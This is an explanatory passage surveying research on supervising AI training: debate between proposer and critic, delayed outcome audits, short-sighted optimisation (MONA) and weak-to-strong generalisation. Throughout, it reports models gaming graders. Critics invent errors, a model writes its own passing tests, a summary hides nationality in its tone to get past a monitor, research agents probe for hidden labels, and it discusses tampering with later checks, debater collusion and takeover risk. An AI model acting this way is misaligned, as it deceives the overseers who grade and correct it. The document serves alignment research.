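The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The lone proposer gamed this judge sooner, and a single critique gave less protection. When the proposer could reply to the critique, training with the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, because a single critique had already kept its verdicts steady.

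In the debates, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer used capital letters and made accusations in reply. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read all three turns than when it read two. Kenton's team calls this a tentative positive sign for debate but admits that the players didn't behave as hoped.

In another test, the prompt told the proposer to produce a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy started very low, but training raised it to about the usual peak, and debate again kept the judge more reliable. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. When the prompt also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic invented errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting them. Even so, the proposer's accuracy improved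 about as much as with an ordinary critic.

The researchers acknowledge that overriding a prompt is a mild test. A model with a hidden goal might not try to win at all. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try their hardest to win. Two copies of a misaligned model could collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to avoid this by starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

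### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic could also game the judge. In early runs, DeepMind's critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, and accuracy collapsed. In the four-probability model, a critic that wins regardless of the answer drives both *a* and *c* towards zero. The proposer then gains nothing from either succeeding or disguising a failure, so it has nothing to learn from.

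The main experiment therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized it for going over. The limit worked, but it also left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton's team thinks debate training will probably teach the players to game the judge unless developers restrict them somehow.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that sometimes lies if the proposer's answers improve, because developers discard the critic after training. They liken the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But they found the critiques disappointing, because although they pointed out specific mistakes, they also contained bold type, capitals and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

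Better critics may be hard to train even when developers know the right answers. In a separate experiment, the DeepMind researchers rewarded the critic for classifying fixed solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic can therefore recognize a wrong answer and still struggle to convince the judge. The judge may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

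Another way to restrain the critic would be to check its objections. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic looks for flaws in a model's output, and an external validator, rather than a judge the critic might persuade, determines whether they are real. This improved factual accuracy and code generation while reducing the amount of checking. The method suits work that is too large to check in full but has flaws that can be checked individually, such as a program that fails on a particular input. It wouldn't help much with an objection that an experiment wasn't worth running.

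### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics. Both were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained on the right answers. But the critic learned to make harsh, baseless attacks, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

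The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because the training compares several attempts at the same problem, so it depends on whether the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, but accepts only 30% and 10% after the critic learns to attack everything. If 90% of the answers are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 86% to 36%. But a right answer is still 20 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one, so the training can still strengthen the better attempts even if the judge rejects most of them. Learning is slower, though, and would stop if the difference disappeared.

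Wells and colleagues treated their result as early evidence that debate might work. Their main plots came from a single random seed, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

Their proposer improved, as DeepMind's did, but the two results differ on whether the judge stays reliable. There are several plausible reasons for this, and Kenton's team suggests the tasks as one. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and the researchers had restricted its reasoning, probably to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are right, a critic finds few real errors and can win the remaining debates only by misleading the judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of the solutions in DeepMind's debate runs were also right at the peak.

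In both studies, stronger judges stayed reliable for longer. When Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, it also began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly. DeepMind's weakened judge became unreliable sooner than the normal one.

Speaking last also gives the critic an advantage, because it can adapt its attack to a solution that the proposer can no longer change. Wells and colleagues partly attribute the baseless attacks to this. But DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the standard format and did much less damage, so speaking last can't be enough on its own. It may be dangerous mainly when the judge is weak and the critic can write at length. To find out, researchers would have to vary the tasks, the judge, the speaking order and the word limit one at a time.

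Small models may also fail to learn to debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with a billion parameters on prover–estimator debate and found that they settled into uninformative strategies. Results from models that small are weak evidence about the protocol.

### Does the critic need training?

DeepMind's results suggest that the critic and proposer should be trained together. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, the proposer did no better than one trained without a critic, and sometimes did worse. Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a less resource-intensive method.

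The researchers used best-of-*n* selection as a stand-in for actually training models. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker model judged the debates. The researchers optimised the proposer by favouring the solutions that the judge was most likely to accept, and the critic by favouring the critiques that most reduced the judge's confidence in a solution.

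Selecting programming solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this, and replacing it with the most damaging of ten critiques barely changed accuracy. Giving the proposer a final rebuttal helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate did better than giving a lone proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

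A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the strongest critique usually helped very little. If that holds in training, developers might do better with several ordinary critics than with one trained to win.

One programming problem illustrates the weakness of selecting critiques by their effect on the judge. The proposed program used a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a small network. After a critique that tried several cases and found no error, the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The strongest critique reduced this to zero. It found a case where the formula gives 6 and asserted that the true value was 4. The true value is 5, because the walk starts in the middle of three points in a row, takes one step to reach an end and then needs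 four more on average to reach the other. The critique correctly concluded that the program was wrong, but the judge's score did not reflect the critique's own arithmetic error.

The disagreement about training the critic may be smaller than it looks. Selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions is much weaker optimisation than a long training run, and because it works on one question at a time, it can't find a trick that fools the judge on every question. A fixed critic may be good enough against a proposer that has been only weakly optimised against it, and then fail as training continues. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic might help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one. On some of its questions, accuracy was also close to the highest the method could reach, which left little for a better critic to add. DeepMind's runs with fixed critics, meanwhile,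 were preliminary, and those critics may simply have been poor. A longer training run that compares fixed and trained critics on the same problems, with the same judge, would settle much of this.

### From mathematics to fuzzy tasks

In mathematics, a critic can point to a wrong line in a calculation, and a competent judge can check it. DeepMind's judge could solve most of the problems itself. On a fuzzy task, the critic may have to argue that an experiment doesn't address the question or that a plan relies on an optimistic assumption. In such cases, Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have much more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

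Mathematics made the judge's job harder in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. Even after accepting a valid criticism, the judge might have to solve the problem again. In a research report, the reasoning matters as well as the conclusion, so finding a serious flaw may be enough to justify a lower score.

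The experiment also gave the proposer no good way to admit failure. The prompt said that every problem was solvable, and the model lost reward if it gave no final answer. In terms of the four-probability model, the experiment had no *d*, the chance that the grader accepts a plainly reported failure. The results show that debate can increase the reward for solving a problem relative to persuasion, but not that a model trained by debate would report a failed experiment. A critic that earns reward whenever the judge rejects the work might even find an honest report of failure easy to attack.

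Known answers also helped the researchers design the debate. Without them, it is easy to notice a critic that wins almost every round, but much harder to tell whether debate under a 150-word limit is sound or the judge is slowly getting worse. A developer working on fuzzy tasks might have to choose the debate rules using math problems and hope that they still work on the fuzzy tasks.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose testing debate on fuzzy tasks with small models as the debaters and the judge. A more powerful model, kept out of training, would judge the answers too, and its judgments would stand in for the ground truth. This would show whether debate stops a model from exploiting weaknesses in the small judge that the powerful model doesn't share. The test would still count a wrong answer as a success if both judges accepted it.

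## Can waiting for real outcomes close the gap?

A judge who grades work as soon as it arrives can only predict how it will turn out. With a delayed outcome check, the developer grades the work, or corrects an earlier grade, after seeing what happened. For example, a market analysis gets no extra reward for being polished if the market then moves against its forecast.

The check can take several forms. A company can rate an assistant's shopping advice after the customer has used the product. It can pay experts to spend a week on a random sample of the work and correct any mistaken grades. It can have a model make forecasts and score each one once the outcome is known. It can also avoid the wait by using results that are already known. If a model's training data ends in December 2024, a developer can show it two research ideas that other people tested in 2025 and ask which worked better. The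 model can't have memorised the answer, because the tests took place after its training data ends.

### How many audits are enough?

An audit gives the developer a second chance to catch a failure that fooled the first grader. In the four-probability model, the grader accepts a disguised failure with probability *c* and a plainly reported one with probability *d*. Suppose the developer then audits each piece of work with probability *q*. An audit exposes a disguised failure with probability *r*, and the model's reward becomes −*L*. Otherwise the first grade stands. A disguised failure now earns *c* − *qr*(*c* + *L*) on average, which is less than the *d* for an honest report when

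*qr* > (*c* − *d*) / (*c* + *L*)

With *c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 0.4 / 1.5, or about 0.27. The developer has to audit 27% of the work if audits expose every disguised failure, and 53% if they expose half. If audits expose only a fifth, even auditing everything isn't enough, because *qr* reaches only 0.2.

A heavier penalty can make up for weak audits. In the last case, any penalty *L* above 1.5 would be enough. But this calculation assumes that audits never penalize honest work by mistake. Suppose the developer audits everything with a penalty of 9, and the audits wrongly reject one in ten real successes. The average reward for a real success then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.1 × 9.9 = −0.09, so the model would earn more by falsely reporting that it had failed.

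Honest mistakes cause a similar problem, because an auditor can't easily tell a model that hid a failure from one that missed it. One benefit is that above the threshold, a model gains reward by catching its own failures, whereas without audits it lost reward. But heavy penalties also discourage justified claims. If reliable audits cover everything, a model maximises its reward by claiming success only when it is at least 58% sure with a penalty of 1, or at least 92% sure with a penalty of 9.

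Studying the first grader's verdicts more closely can't replace audits. Moya, Thornley and Lin proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that a complete record of training, with every answer and verdict, looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. The proof leaves out anything the developer knows independently, such as that editing the tests is cheating. In one of their experiments, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it.

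After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training to push the model away from the errors they found, 95.2% were right. Auditing every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%. However, the audits were always correct, and the model had essentially one way to get wrong answers accepted, so the errors in the sample closely resembled the rest.

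Random audits did much worse in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), in which Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The model could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. When the experiment began, about a quarter of its attempts were already successful cheats. An audit ran the problem's real tests. With the rewards rescaled, an accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an exposed cheat usually −1. The formula therefore puts the threshold at (1 − 0) / (1 + 1), or 50%.

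| Accepted answers audited | Reward for an exposed cheat | Cheating in the last ten training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A random third | −1 | 45.6–55.8% |
| Up to a third, starting with problems that few attempts passed | −1 | near 0% |
| All | 0 | 1.4–21.1% |
| All | −1 | 0% |

Auditing a random third fell short of the threshold, and the model kept cheating. The fourth row also fits, because with no penalty the threshold is 100%. Auditing everything then only removes the advantage of cheating and gives the model no reason to stop.

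The targeted audits succeeded below the threshold because the formula treats all disguised failures alike, whereas this training method boosts a disguised failure most when few other attempts at the same problem pass. An attempt gets a boost of 3.75 in the method's units if it is the only one of 16 to pass, but only 0.56 if twelve pass. Auditing the problems with few passes first removes the biggest boosts, and it took about half as many audits as choosing at random. Auditing a fifth of accepted answers this way was also enough, but a tenth was not.

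The second check in this experiment was easy to run and reliable. Li and colleagues warn that a check with blind spots would push the model towards them. In the formula, *r* would fall as training went on. The developer might not notice, because audits would also find fewer failures if the model were becoming more honest.

### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues trained two shopping assistants, and the more truthful one learned from a simulated customer who waited for the outcome before judging. The customer talked to the assistant, chose a product and learned whether it had the feature they wanted, then compared two such conversations and picked the better one. The researchers simulated the purchases because they couldn't reasonably make real people live with thousands of bad ones.

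A customer who rates advice immediately has to predict whether the product will suit them, and the assistant's words influence that prediction. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on how the assistant described it, so false optimism no longer helps the assistant. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes. That is true for lies about the product, but an assistant could still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates.

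When real people tried the assistants, those who used the one trained on outcomes averaged 0.43, compared with −0.16 for the other group on the same scale. Their regret rate was 23%, compared with 64%. Their ratings hardly changed when they found out what they had bought. Some of the improvement carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On one set of tests for made-up information, training on outcomes raised the original model's average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings resulted in a score of 0.43.

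This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the outcome here was simple. The simulator had a table of each television's resolution. To simulate whether a company's five-year strategy would work, someone would have to model the company, its competitors and its customers, and judging that model would itself be a hard-to-supervise task.

### Forecasts that resolve

Scoring a forecast takes no judgement once the outcome is known. The model gives a probability *p* that something will happen, *y* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the reward is −(*p* − *y*)², the negative of the Brier score. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected reward of −0.21, and a forecast of 100% has an expected reward of −0.30. Overclaiming therefore lowers the average reward, even though the overconfident forecast is right most of the time.

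In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and on similar generated questions. The model also saw news headlines from before the date of each forecast. On 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Combining seven forecasts from the trained model gave 0.190. OpenAI's o1, which was probably far larger, scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

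The outcomes were hard to learn from. A standard training method rescales the rewards within each question, which shrinks the large penalty for a confident mistake. With this method, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the rescaling, only 8% were that extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. The researchers had to add penalties for nonsense and for missing explanations.

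Later results are mixed but mostly encouraging. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the difference between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also let the model search for its own evidence during training. The model's calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to search less. On 265 questions, it practically tied with Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 to Claude's 0.256 (lower is better). On the usual scale, both would have scored slightly better by answering 50% every time.

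All of these models trained on events that were already over. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited for real outcomes. Each evening their system gave a model 500 questions about the next day and stored its searches and forecasts. A day later it filled in the rewards and then updated the model. Over eight days, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated. But the system discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't retrieve their answers on time. Discarding them wasted feedback and may also have skewed the training, since postponed or disputed events probably differ from those that resolve on schedule. Han and colleagues leave longer delays as an open problem.

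### Learning from finished research

Research is closer to the work that developers struggle to grade. Many ideas look promising but fail when tried. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time, such as o3, did no better than chance at picking which of two ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Models can learn some of this skill from past results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models also started near chance but improved after training on recorded benchmark results. Most of them did best on pairs of ideas whose results differed most.

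Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the delayed outcome. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from titles and abstracts. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the training period. The model also got better at picking the paper with the higher peer-review score, and the gains persisted when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic.

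Citations partly measure fashion, and they miss work that people recognise late. A larger problem arose when Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of this model to grade another model's research ideas. The grader predicted from a title and abstract how people would receive a paper that nobody had written. The reward therefore no longer waited for real citations, and a model could learn to exploit the grader like any other reward model. A panel of other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time, but the figure was already 73% when the grader used in training had never learned from citations. Nobody ran the experiments to see whether the ideas worked.

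In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turned a model's ideas for training language models into code, ran the experiments and rewarded the model according to the results. The average result improved, but the best one did not, because the model settled on simple ideas that reliably gave small improvements. The model earned its reward honestly this way, but most people want something different from research.

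Running experiments also takes a lot of compute. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on about 2,600 experimental records that together took more than 171,000 hours on H100 chips, or roughly 66 hours each. Reinforcement learning can easily use 2,600 attempts in a few training steps. In the same paper, learning from such records, which takes less compute, made a model better at predicting which untested changes would help. Under a fixed budget for selecting experiments, this raised the best improvement found by 15.8%.

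### Slow, noisy and missing outcomes

Waiting a day for an outcome is inconvenient, but waiting five years makes the feedback almost useless for training. By the time a company learns whether a model's strategy worked, it will have replaced that model several times. It could train a newer model on the old record, but that model would probably make different mistakes.

Luck also affects outcomes. Suppose good business plans succeed 60% of the time and mediocre ones 50%. To detect this difference at two standard errors, a developer would need the results of about 200 plans of each kind. Luck doesn't give gaming a reward advantage, but it can make outcomes a very weak signal of quality.

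Long projects also make it hard to tell which actions deserve credit. An agent might take 5,000 actions over several days and receive one verdict a month later. The simplest training methods reward all these actions equally. If the project succeeds even though the agent skipped a test and left this out of its summary, training reinforces the omission along with the good work. An outcome check can only discourage dishonesty that affects the outcome, so an auditor has to look for the rest separately.

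Some outcomes never arrive, such as those of plans a company rejects or models too dangerous to deploy. Others arrive too late to prevent harm. A penalty can change the next version of a model, but it can't restore a deleted database or recall a drug that patients have already taken. For mistakes like these, somebody has to judge the work before anyone acts on it, which is the immediate grading that the delayed check was supposed to replace.

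### Tampering with the later check

Delayed rewards may also teach models to influence the later evaluation. In the essay on misaligned behaviour in current models, Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes how a model could come to pursue reward over longer and longer periods, and tamper with the world in lasting ways so that its work is judged well later. The tampering could be as modest as deleting a log or choosing a flattering measure of success. Greenblatt thinks, with many caveats, that this could eventually lead to an AI takeover as models become more capable and the periods grow longer.

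The audit calculation shows how little tampering it would take to make gaming worthwhile. Suppose a developer audits 40% of the work and exposes 80% of the disguised failures it audits. Then *qr* is 0.32, above the threshold of 0.27. If the model hides enough evidence to cut the exposure rate to 60%, *qr* falls to 0.24 and gaming again has the higher expected reward.

The danger differs greatly between forms of delayed check. A model can't change tomorrow's weather or the results of experiments that ended before its training began. If an auditor examines a copy of the work that was sealed when the agent finished, the agent has to do any tampering before then. The objection is strongest when the reward depends on months of consequences that the model can still influence, which is also when a delayed check would add most to immediate judgement.

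### Keeping the model short-sighted

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed nearly the opposite of waiting for outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action for its effect on all later rewards. At step *i* of a task with *T* steps, it maximises

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

sometimes with less weight on later terms. Under their method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the training maximises only

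*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is the grader's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The model can still carry out long plans, but only through steps that the grader expects to help. Training no longer rewards an early action for making a later trick possible.

One test used a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push just one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. An agent trained on the total reward learned to put one block in front of the camera and then push both blocks into the hole. The short-sighted agent pushed in one block, as intended. Obstructing the camera is close to tampering with a later check, though in a toy setting.

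In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, which made the code easy to write too. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code.

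In the third test, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model encoded the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

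Farquhar and colleagues then let the approval depend on outcomes. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of a decision-making model and used the result as the summary's reward. The cheating came back because the summary's tone also influenced the fixed model. They present this as a warning about the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend, and argue that approval based on foresight will be safer for models much more capable than people.

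MONA and hindsight mostly address different failures, though. The shopping assistant's lie to a customer is a single step, and MONA doesn't address single steps that look better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining MONA with scalable oversight. Hindsight catches the lie because the product turns out to be wrong, but it becomes risky when the outcome also depends on things the model arranged in advance.

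MONA also relies on the grader's foresight, which is weakest on hard-to-evaluate tasks. In the grid world, quite inaccurate approval could still produce good behaviour if the agent looked a few steps ahead. But a grader who can't tell whether an experiment is worth running will approve the ones that look worthwhile, so the gap between appearance and substance reappears at every step. The method also gives up good strategies that the grader doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before it proved brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's models.

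A developer could try to get the benefits of both methods by training the grader on outcomes while keeping the working model short-sighted. A grader trained on thousands of finished projects might predict quite well which experiments would succeed, and it could approve each step without waiting. But Farquhar and colleagues point out a danger in relying on very good predictors, using the example of a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might spot the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict that the model would score well. Their bets would raise the approval, and the grader would reward the trick without detecting it.

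## Can training on checkable tasks carry over to tasks nobody can check?

Better graders, debates and audits all aim to score hard-to-evaluate work more accurately. A developer could instead leave that work unscored and train the model only on proxy tasks, which are checkable tasks chosen in the hope that skill and honesty will carry over to uncheckable ones. If research proposals never earn reward, training can't directly teach a model to write proposals that fool a grader. But as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed fee, removing the reward also removes a direct incentive to do the work well, so good habits must come from elsewhere.

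### The optimistic case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects skills to carry over on a large scale. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at that text didn't help much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and picked up abilities that nobody had specifically trained, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices.

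Reinforcement learning began narrowly with maths competitions, then expanded to code and now many other tasks. Amodei expects generalisation to increase as the range of tasks grows, and said that skills already carry over substantially from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. Amodei was still unsure about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. If progress falls short, Amodei thinks models will master everything verifiable but only some of the rest.

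Bowkis and colleagues reply that success on some fuzzy tasks is weaker evidence of carry-over than it seems. People judge writing fairly well, so developers can train models on it directly, and the skill didn't need to carry over from maths. Human judgement can't guide training in the same way on research questions that people systematically misjudge.

An experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives each side some support. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts per run, and varied only the prompts and the reward.

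| Training | Maths problems solved | Programming problems solved | Win rate in open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths, with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, with checked answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Half maths and half chat, with a reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

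Training on maths improved programming by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only to about half the level that direct training reached. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, didn't close the gap. It won 30.3% of its conversations.

An AI judged the conversations, so the last column measures its approval, and some of the advantage of direct training may be polish. On a second benchmark, though, the gap persisted after a correction for length and formatting. The similar gains in maths and programming are also ambiguous, because even chat training, which never used a correct answer, produced them. Reinforcement learning may therefore have mostly brought out abilities the model already had, which is easier than teaching it a new skill that carries over.

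### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers especially want skills to carry over from problems people can check to harder problems of the same kind. In results from 2024, models trained on easy examples often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard ones. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which measured difficulty by model performance rather than human judgment, found that training on only easy or only hard data carried over poorly to other levels. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) sorted problems into five difficulty levels and found that models trained on the hardest two did better at every level than models trained on the easier three. If that holds generally, the most useful training problems will often be the ones people are worst at grading.

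In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) show that a skill can fail to carry over even when a model has learned it properly. They gave a model a short program that turns one string of digits into another and asked for two inputs that would produce a given output. The model learned to work backwards through the program and reached about 90% accuracy, even on programs it hadn't seen in training.

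On harder versions, the model often stopped working backwards and guessed whole strings instead. It worked backwards in 85% of its original attempts but in fewer than half on three of the four harder versions. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was more inputs to find, but fell to 6% when the programs also changed the length of the string. The model had already used the right method successfully, and it wasn't gaming the grader.

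Mixing in problems that had only one possible answer nearly doubled the model's use of the right method on the harder versions and greatly improved its accuracy, even though the added problems were no harder overall and looked less like the test. This supports Amodei's emphasis on a wide range of tasks, but it also shows how hard it is to predict which tasks will help. Pang and Wang could find out which ones did only because they could check the answers to the harder problems.

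### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced an experiment that imitates people supervising a model more capable than themselves. A small, weak model plays the part of the people. It labels a set of examples, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels:

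performance gap recovered = (student trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student would get 80% right after training on correct labels. If the student gets 72% right after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6, of the gap. A student that matches its teacher scores 0.

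A student model can surpass its teacher because it may already have much of the ability it needs, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. It has trouble learning the teacher's random mistakes but can learn systematic ones. In early experiments, students often beat their teachers but still fell well short of students trained on correct labels.

AI agents have since found much better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. One task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

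One of the agents' simpler methods, which recovered 0.75, kept only half of the teacher's labels. It favoured labels that matched those of similar examples, using the strong model's internal activity to judge similarity. This removes isolated mistakes, but if a teacher mislabels a whole group of similar examples, as people do when they share a bias, the wrong labels will match one another and may be kept.

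The 0.97 probably overstates the progress, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time. Results on other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging maths answers and 0.47 in judging code. The second-best recovered 0.75 in maths but made the results on code worse. The researchers also tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one method there and used a crude way of reading the model's preferences.

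The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths, one agent ignored the teacher and used the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. Others found correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected. They could detect them partly because the task had definite correct answers, which were kept out of the agents' reach.

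Another approach is to train a separate small network to predict which of the teacher's labels are right. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained such a network on the teacher's internal activity, using questions with known answers. They then applied it to different question collections and trained students only on the labels it rated most reliable. On general-knowledge questions, these students did nearly as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. But the network became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

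Their results also show that the performance gap recovered can overstate how much a student learned from its teacher. One teacher was right 52.6% of the time. Its student was right 77.3% of the time before any training and 85.2% after training on correct labels. The untrained student would score (77.3 − 52.6) / (85.2 − 52.6), or 0.76, without learning anything from its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score. By that measure, training on all kinds of weak labels without filtering recovered 82% of the possible improvement, and filtering raised this to 96%.

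Both measures require correct answers, at least for testing. On a task that nobody can check, a developer could train a student on human labels but couldn't calculate how much of the gap it had recovered. Anthropic hopes that methods that work across many checkable areas could later be used to train models to judge fuzzier work, such as how well someone has planned a research project. The mixed results on code and in production suggest that this will take a much wider range of tests. A tiny model's mistakes may also be easier for a student to disregard than human mistakes, because the student learned from text full of human beliefs and biases.

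### Why a proxy is hard to validate

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks in AI safety research. The true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. The proxy is easy to grade because the developer can compare each prediction with a recorded result. It also looks relevant, since a model that predicts these results well may have learned a lot about what makes other models tell the truth.

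Suppose, though, that most existing evaluations are easy to recognise as tests, and models behave better when they recognise one. A researcher model could learn this and predict the results with 95% accuracy. If asked to design a new experiment, it might propose another recognisable test, in which a dishonest model would also behave well. Despite the researcher model's accurate predictions, its experiment would be no better at revealing dishonesty than the old ones. The developer couldn't detect this flaw by running the experiment, because a good result could mean either that the tested model was honest or that the experiment was bad.

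The proxy can therefore teach the model only as much about honesty as the existing evaluations measure. Predicting a result also starts with a finished design, so the proxy leaves out the designer's work of deciding which behaviour would count as dishonest and which alternative explanations to rule out.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about a related problem, that performance may drop when a model moves from training to real use. Developers can reduce that drop by continuing to train on data from real use. But if nobody can grade the true task, more of this data doesn't show whether the proxy was good.

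They see two ways to validate a proxy. A developer could understand generalisation well enough to predict which skills will carry over, or get better at judging the true task, for instance by breaking it into parts that people can check. A developer who can judge the true task could train on it directly, but it might be cheaper to train on the proxy and use the expensive judgements only to test the result.

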